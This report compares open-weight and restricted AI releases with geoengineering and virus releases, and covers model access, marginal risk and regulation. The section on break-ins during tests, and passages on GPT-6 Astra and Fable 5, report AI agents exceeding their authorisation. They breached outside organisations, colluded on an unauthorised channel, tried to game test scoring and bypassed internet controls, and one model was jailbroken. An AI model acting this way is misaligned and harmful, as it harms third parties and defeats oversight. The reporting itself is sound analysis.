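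In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a copy that anyone could download. This kind of restriction lasts only as long as every recipient respects it. If 1,000 people receive the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. A developer may lose control of the weights even if it has given them to few outsiders. In 2022 Stability AI at first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

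In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step. OpenAI had released a preview of a similar model, o1, four months earlier, but kept it on its own servers. R1 rivalled o1 at about one thirtieth of the cost, according to a newsletter summarised on *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. OpenAI's decision not to publish o1's weights therefore did little to keep similar abilities out of public hands, because a company in another country chose to publish the weights of its own model.

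R1's practical effect was probably smaller than its reputation suggests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that no one used it for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but they are right that a model can match a rival on tests and still be much less useful. They think two Chinese open models from 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

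### Sulphur, iron, viruses and weights

The table compares an open-weight release with the earlier cases.

| | Sulphur in the stratosphere | Iron in the ocean | Rabbit viruses | Published AI weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material needed | Millions of tonnes a year and a new fleet for 1°C of cooling | About 100 tonnes and a fishing boat | Two infected rabbits | A file, plus computers to run it |
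| Speed of spread | Cooling within months | A bloom within weeks | From France to Britain in about a year | Worldwide within hours |
| Reversibility | Particles mostly gone a year or two after flights stop | Nobody can remove the iron, but the bloom fades | None once the virus is established | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Visibility to outsiders | High for a large programme | Satellites can show the bloom | Sick animals, but not who released the virus | High for the release, low for private use |
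| Source of harm | The release | The release | The release | Mostly users' choices |
| Who benefits | Places that gain from cooling | Perhaps fishers and sellers of carbon credits | Farmers and foresters | Users anywhere, including defenders |
| Capable actors | About ten states for 1°C by 2050 | Anyone with a boat and a few million dollars | Anyone with an infected animal | Perhaps a dozen companies to train a leading model, but anyone to copy it |
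| Can one country contain the effects? | No | Only partly, because of currents | Rarely on a continent | No |

Building a leading AI model takes huge computing power and scarce expertise, which makes it more like building a fleet of aircraft than infecting a rabbit. Copying a finished model takes neither, and even a very large one can fit on a portable hard drive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), which would take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Running a model of that size still requires many specialised processors, so not everyone who has a copy can use it immediately. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people practical access to it, which also depends on hardware and technical skill.

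Releasing an AI model differs from releasing an organism in what outsiders can observe. If someone releases a virus that kills rabbits, a foreign government may not know who did it, but it can estimate the effect by counting dead rabbits. If a developer releases an open-weight model, the government knows who published it and can download and test it the same day, but usually cannot see who else is running it or for what purpose. If an attack follows, investigators may be unable to tell which model the attackers used, or whether they used one at all.

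AI models differ most from substances and organisms in the source of harm. Each tonne of sulphur reflects sunlight whoever released it, and everyone gets the same combination of cooling and side effects. A model's effects depend on what each user does with it. People used GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar and write games. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. A government that prevents a release prevents these uses as well as the harmful ones.

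Harmless use by most people is reassuring only if the rest cannot do much damage. If ten million people use a model and one in a million wants to cause a disaster, that is ten people. They would hardly matter if the model only helped them write spam, but if it gave them real help in making a pandemic virus, that would matter more than all the everyday uses such as correcting grammar.

Models can also help the people they endanger. A company that fears hackers can use an open model to find its own weaknesses, whereas a country that fears drought cannot use the sulphur someone else releases to protect its crops. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the company investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had first tried American hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the material it needed to analyse because they could not distinguish an investigator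 from an attacker, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open models can help defenders, but it doesn't show that only open models could have helped. Safeguards kept hosted models from helping Hugging Face, and a developer can relax those safeguards for customers it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic already ask organisations to register for their strongest security models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A victim that hasn't registered in advance, or is in a country the developer doesn't serve, would still need an open model.

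### How much time does withholding buy?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers delays the spread of the model's abilities until someone else publishes an equally capable one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January, on an index that combines many tests. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

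| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Open models have stayed within a year of closed ones, but the figures don't show them steadily catching up. AISI's narrower gap was for open models that had caught up with closed ones released before April 2026, when two new closed models were unusually large advances. Epoch AI's later estimate was for GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. It matched the scores of the best closed models from early 2026, so it had apparently not caught up with the April models.

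The lag also depends on the task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a task it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, which was not among the leaders at the time. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

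A single benchmark can be misleading. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, in Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known security flaws. Epoch AI's broader measure put it half a year behind. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says the usual comparisons run every model in the same simple setup instead of the software each was trained to use.

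Whether a few months are enough depends on what defenders have to do. They can find and repair many software flaws in that time if they have early access to the best closed models, but users have to install the repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Biological defences take much longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that defending against a new pandemic virus would take years even in the best case. A four-month delay would help very little against that danger unless developers also used it to decide not to publish.

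The lag also depends partly on which models companies choose to publish, and it would grow if Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek kept their next ones private. In the week that Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, urged his audience at a conference in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI. But The Wire China suggests that China may now need to set limits.

### Rivals instead of altruists

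Each developer decides for itself whether to publish a model, so the unilateralist's curse applies. Developers can misjudge even their own models. Z.ai wrote on the page for *GLM-5.3* that the model's cyber ability had developed faster than the company expected.

Only a few companies can reach a new level of ability at first, but others catch up, so the number who can decide whether to release such a model grows over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of leading models within a year or less. By then, far more people can run a model with that ability, so a company that still withholds its own protects hardly anyone.

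Companies also differ from the altruists in the theory because they compete. Meta's open Llama models undercut rivals with closed models without hurting Meta's advertising business, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, and the chip maker Nvidia gains when many small firms build their own systems.

Commercial interest can also favour secrecy. OpenAI kept its 2020 model, GPT-3, on its own servers partly so it could respond to misuse and partly to earn revenue. A company with the best model can charge for access, while a company slightly behind may win more customers and attention by giving its model away. If so, rivalry would tend to produce the pattern Epoch AI measured, in which the leading models are closed and models a few months older are freely available.

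Rivals also influence each other's release decisions. When one company publishes a model, the next can argue that its own similar model adds no new danger. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model, gpt-oss, for dangerous abilities and published it. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with models of similar capability but no comparable evaluations. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders had no way to check their reasoning.

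### The case for open weights and the case against

In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, the Trump administration weighed action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Well over a hundred companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own models or paying the highest prices. They also argued that customers can keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition between many developers should lower prices and keep a few organizations from controlling AI.

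Outside scrutiny is a strong but limited reason to release a model's weights. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and AISI's transparency team relies on them. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, so nobody can repeat experiments done on those versions. But as Kapoor and colleagues note, weights do not reveal the training data, which researchers need to trace a model's biases.

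Open weights also reduce one country's dependence on another. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports of a weakness in their safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Such a decision could cut off a foreign hospital that relied on a hosted model, whereas the hospital could keep running an open model on its own computers.

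Hosted access is also unilateral in its own way. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for its users, wherever they live. Unlike a release of sulphur, which gives the people beneath it no power over the technology, an open-weight release gives users in affected states more power over it. It also gives that power to criminals in those states and everywhere else.

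The companies behind the letter concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still think openness is safer overall, because closed models can also fail or be hacked, and because more people can find and fix the flaws in open ones. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, goes further and treats government restriction as a bigger danger than the models.

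Amodei agrees with much of the letter. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology. The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos makes a similar point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, saying that hospitals, unlike criminal groups, cannot change their tactics in a week.

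Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show which side is right. The disagreement about attackers and defenders may have different answers for cyberattacks and for disease, since defenders can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population.

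### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. If criminals with existing tools would hack 100 hospitals next year, and a new open model would raise that to 103, its marginal risk is three more hacked hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues made this idea central to the debate in 2024. They measured the added risk relative to what people could already do with closed models and older technology such as web search.

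Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists. An analyst should specify who might do what with the model, estimate how large that risk already is, and assess how well existing defences work. The analyst should then gather evidence of the risk the model adds, assess how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to research on seven kinds of misuse, they found that most studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk. In July 2024, the NTIA, an American government agency that advises on communications policy, recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

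*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) is among the most direct evidence that the marginal risk of releasing a model can be small. OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, compared it with other models, and concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk. But they could not give every rival model the same training, most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and the company was judging its own product.

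Newer evidence is more worrying, at least about cyberattacks. The Firefox result shows that an open model can now do work that used to require a skilled attacker, at a price many criminals could afford. In August 2026, according to Axios, the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Neither finding alone measures marginal risk, because a capable attacker might have managed without the model, but they make the 2024 assessments a poor guide to current models.

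On the other side, CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. Anyone who could use those models freely would gain little from GLM-5.2. But the closed models' developers watch for misuse and block many requests. These safeguards stopped even Hugging Face, a legitimate user, which suggests that they would hinder some attackers too. Both camps can therefore cite the incident, since the open model was useful to a defender because it lacked restrictions that might have slowed an attacker.

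Comparing each new open model only with the best one already available can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than that one, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the danger is 2.6 times as great. OpenAI's researchers warned about this and recommended that developers consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

Few evaluations follow the 2024 method. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear. The evidence is therefore too weak to establish whether open weights are safe in general.

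Marginal risk also differs between countries, because it depends on how well people can defend themselves. A bank with a large security team may repair a flaw within days of learning about it, while a hospital with old software and no security staff may leave the same flaw open for years. An assessment based on the defences of American companies will underestimate the risk to a hospital like this in a poor country.

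## What has followed when AI developers decided alone what to release?

In 2026 American developers held back or delayed several of their most capable models, and foreign governments spent months asking for access to them. The companies and, increasingly, the US government made these decisions. The US government had two models shut down worldwide in a single evening. No other state managed to block or force a release. AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers during testing, so some effects crossed borders without anyone deciding to release a model.

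### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The company had discussed the model with US officials, but the first group given access included no organisation from the European Union, according to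 ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026).

European banks still gained something from this arrangement, because they use the same browsers and operating systems as American banks and could install the fixes. But they could not use the model to search their own software for flaws, and at a large bank that software may be decades old.

Financial regulators abroad reacted within days. Supervisors at the European Central Bank prepared to ask banks how ready they were for the risks of Anthropic's new model, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). Large American banks had access to the model first, and Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for every institution to have it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources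 say* (2026). He wanted to keep competition fair and prevent misuse.

The White House was also an obstacle to wider access. At the end of April it opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The administration cited security and a shortage of computing power.

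A month later, British banks still lacked access to Mythos. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model but that the request had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to CNA's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. He thought purely national responses would fail because banks are so closely connected. Some security experts told Reuters that fears of unrestrained hacking with the model were overstated.

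On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards. An organisation that waited five months for access could therefore lose most of the time gained by Anthropic's restraint.

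The European Union also had to ask for access to Mythos, and Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to request it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days, Anthropic invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to join the programme. Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly offering the Commission its own model with similar skills, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

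### Who stopped Claude Fable 5, and why?

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

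Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a US government order under export control law to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

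The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. US officials worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

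Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, all available before Fable, could produce the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which the American government could not order shut down. If the test was fair, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it acknowledged that someone would probably find a more general jailbreak eventually. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the evidence.

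Foreign governments had no part in the decision, but it affected them immediately. ENISA learned that it would not get the access it had been promised. Some existing partners, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the EU then opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could no longer grant access on its own.

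The government restored access in stages, first allowing more than 100 "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5 on 26 June. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, objected that nobody knew how officials had picked the organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

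On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In its announcement, the company promised the US government, but no other government, early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before release.

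*The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the shutdown was not a deliberate "kill switch" for Europe. On this reading, officials wanted to deal with a safety problem and framed the order around nationality because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. The argument is persuasive about the shutdown itself, since Americans lost the models too, but it explains less about why American organisations then recovered Mythos 5 while foreign ones waited. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

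ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. It did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). AISI, which had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not receive Mythos 5.1 either. ECO, citing the *Financial Times*, quotes a British government source as saying security officials feared this was "a sign of what is to come".

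In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions. Foreign defenders therefore have a way to apply, but the company still sets the conditions.

### OpenAI's releases

In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request and gave it the partners' details. President Trump had signed an executive order that month setting up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful models. Both companies wanted a fixed procedure instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

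GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, when OpenAI released it to selected organisations. Paying subscribers got access over the following days. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that it was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

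The company set this schedule itself. It let some foreign bodies examine the model, including AISI and ENISA, but neither had a veto. AISI tested the model before release. ENISA had access by 10 September, according to a Commission spokesman cited in *UE obține acces la Mythos 5* (Sfrijan, 2026).

The British tests were useful because their results were less favourable to Astra than OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. For the British tests, AISI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests and put Astra in a simulated network. Astra attacked software suppliers outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated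 supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

The tests presented different situations, so both results can be right, but they rank the models in opposite orders. A foreign government that had seen only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra was much safer than the other model.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is good evidence that a developer can hold back a product for safety reasons when no law forces it to. OpenAI made the decision alone, just as it would have decided on a release, and the decision protected people abroad who had no way to demand it.

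OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, only seven weeks after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both new models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

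Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra to use, so within 11 weeks of releasing its first Critical model, OpenAI was selling a cheaper version at the same risk level. Foreign customers benefit from the lower price, but their governments now depend on OpenAI's filters to keep malicious users from accessing the dangerous abilities.

Other developers kept publishing model weights, which nobody can take back. After Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, the Chinese company Xiaomi published MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September and claimed that it outscored both on a general index of ability, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Each company decided for itself to publish, and anyone abroad could download the models without permission from the developer or its government. A foreign bank without access to Mythos could at least use one of them to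 check its software.

### Break-ins during tests

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until four days after that disclosure that its own agents had probably carried out the break-in during a cybersecurity test.

METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

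Earlier, in June, an agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only after a delay, and until then its officials could not check which files the agent had opened, warn anyone affected or look for the same weakness elsewhere.

Anthropic had similar failures. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Harmful software that Mythos 5 had published online ran on 15 systems.

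These incidents show a weakness in any system of control that begins at release. Requiring government approval before the release of every new model would not have prevented the Medicare intrusion, because the agent was still being tested. Preventing it would have required rules on how companies isolate and monitor their models during development.

The developers responded mostly on their own authority, choosing when to pause work and remaining free to choose when to resume it. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after an agent in a training run got past controls on its internet access, the company announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic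 halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training.

There may be other incidents that nobody has detected or disclosed. Hugging Face noticed an intruder before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and a target with weaker security might have noticed nothing. The published cases also come from companies that investigated themselves and disclosed what they found, so these cases don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are more careless than developers that have reported no break-ins.

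### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that gives foreign authorities power over American and Chinese developers. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The developer must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must notify the Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can still release the model in Europe without the Commission's approval.

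Under the Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence can skip much of the required documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The most capable open models are therefore likely to face the same safety duties as closed ones.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information about a model and access to it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers matter to a company with many European customers, but they would have much less effect on a developer that had no business in Europe and had already published its model's weights.

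The Act is also tied to the European market, so it poorly fits the events of 2026. European officials wanted access to Mythos Preview partly because Anthropic was not offering it generally. If an agent being tested in California breaks into a European hospital, the developer may not yet have put that model on the European market and may never do so.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The law would not shorten a delay like the one before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack unless the developer already knew what its agents had done. It also does not require developers to report to foreign governments, so Australia would still depend on American officials or the company to warn it.

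| Measure | What it requires | Must the developer get permission before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, and for the riskiest models notification, testing and incident reports | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing binding; it sets up voluntary vetting | No |
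| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | A licence to give foreign nationals access to the named models | Yes, while the order lasted |
| White House accord | Nothing binding; companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor | No |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing binding on developers | No |

Of these measures, only export control made a developer wait for permission, and it existed to protect American security. Officials applying it have no duty to consider whether a model might harm people in Australia, or whether withholding one might leave British banks exposed.

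### Promises and calls to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI.

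Evaluators inside a company could see a model during training, when the break-ins happened, which is an advantage over testing it shortly before release. But Amodei's pledge binds nobody outside Anthropic, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away. The proposal would do more for affected states if evaluators had to report serious incidents to those states.

Coordination on pace is harder because if two companies agree to wait and a third does not, the third gains customers and the danger still arises. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he noted that his company had delayed its own model over safety and security concerns. Amodei's critics can fairly add that the leading companies have the most to gain from an agreement that stops others from catching up. That would be a reason to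 let someone independent set the pace, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An audit could uncover problems that a company would rather not publish, but the accord is not legally enforceable, and all six companies are American.

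A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Most of the leading models come from these two countries, so a warning between them could matter a great deal. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes an arrangement that includes only these two governments. The talks give neither government the power to approve or refuse the other's releases.

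### Did affected states have any say?

A few governments had some influence. Britain's institute tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, ENISA obtained several models through negotiation, and the EU can now fine a developer or make it withdraw a model from the European market. None of this gave them a right to be asked before a release, and a company can end voluntary access with its next model, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1.

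People downwind of a sulphur release or near a fertilised patch of ocean had no more say than people affected by AI developers' decisions, but in those cases the affected states wanted the actor to stop. With AI, many affected states wanted the technology for their own defence and could not get it. In both cases, the actor's home state had far more power over the outcome than the affected countries.

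## Which measures could restrain a lone deployer, and what would they cost?

Governments have six main ways to restrain a lone deployer: a ban, prior licensing, liability backed by insurance, control through suppliers and customers, monitoring, and countermeasures. Most work only if they are in place before deployment. They also tend to burden universities and public bodies most, since these ask for permission.

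The table applies each measure to four situations from the recorded cases: a rabbit virus that is already spreading, a ship putting iron into the high seas, a balloon company with about half a million dollars, and an AI model whose weights people have already downloaded.

| Measure | Spreading virus | Ship on the high seas | Poor balloon company | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Too late | Works if the home state joins and enforces it | Works until the company moves | Too late for existing copies |
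| Licence | Too late | Works if the home state licenses its companies everywhere | Works until the company moves | Too late, but can cover the next model |
| Liability and insurance | Only if someone identifies the culprit | Works if the owner has assets | Liability deters little, insurance more | Hard to apply, because users do the harm |
| Suppliers, hosts and buyers | No special supplies needed | Ports can refuse entry | Buyers can stop paying | Cloud companies can refuse to run large models |
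| Monitoring | Shows where to vaccinate | Shows the bloom after the release | Reports can reveal the launches | Reveals little about private use |
| Countermeasures | Vaccines protect some animals | Nobody can remove the iron | Pointless at this scale | Defenders can repair their software |

### A ban on solar geoengineering

The best-known proposal for a ban is the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which began with an open letter from 60 policy experts in 2022. Governments that joined would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy it or promote it in international bodies. More than 400 scientists have signed a call for a ban, according to Scientific American.

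The campaign's main argument is political. The letter, quoted in HOLO's *Experts Call for a Solar Geoengineering Ban*, claims that nobody could govern deployment worldwide "in a fair, inclusive and effective manner". *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026) points out that models of a well-run programme assume countries will cooperate for at least a century. If they won't, research makes the technology easier to use without making it easier to control. Some former supporters of research have also turned against the technology. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, is by a writer who backed research for years but changed his mind as the discussion became more practical.

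Many researchers reply that a ban would stop the wrong people, because universities would obey it while companies or armed forces that publish less would carry on. Michael Thompson of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering told Green, in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream*, that research will proceed anyway and that the question is who shapes and governs it. Private money could keep research going under a ban. About half of the roughly $340 million spent on research into reflecting sunlight from 2007 to 2025 was public, according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament.

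But the agreement would also hurt companies such as Stardust, which needs patents and government customers that member states would deny it. Make Sunsets sells to the public, so it could keep launching from any country that had not joined. A ban would therefore restrain large-scale stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which needs a fleet and several bases, more effectively than balloons or viruses. New Zealand refused to admit the rabbit virus in 1997, but farmers prepared it in kitchen blenders and spread it anyway.

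### Two small experiments

Opponents have already stopped two small experiments without a ban. One was SCoPEx, a Harvard University project that would have released up to about two kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon in the stratosphere to see how the particles behaved. Its first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, would have tested the equipment with no particles on board. According to Marcus, the Saami, the region's indigenous people, objected that the project violated their philosophy towards the Earth and did nothing about the causes of climate change. The Swedish company that was to launch the balloon withdrew, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

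In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They were studying cloud brightening, which would use salt particles to make low clouds over the sea reflect more sunlight. This test was too small to change any clouds. Residents complained that nobody had consulted them, and the city halted the spraying. Its consultants found no measurable health risk, but the council refused in June to let it resume.

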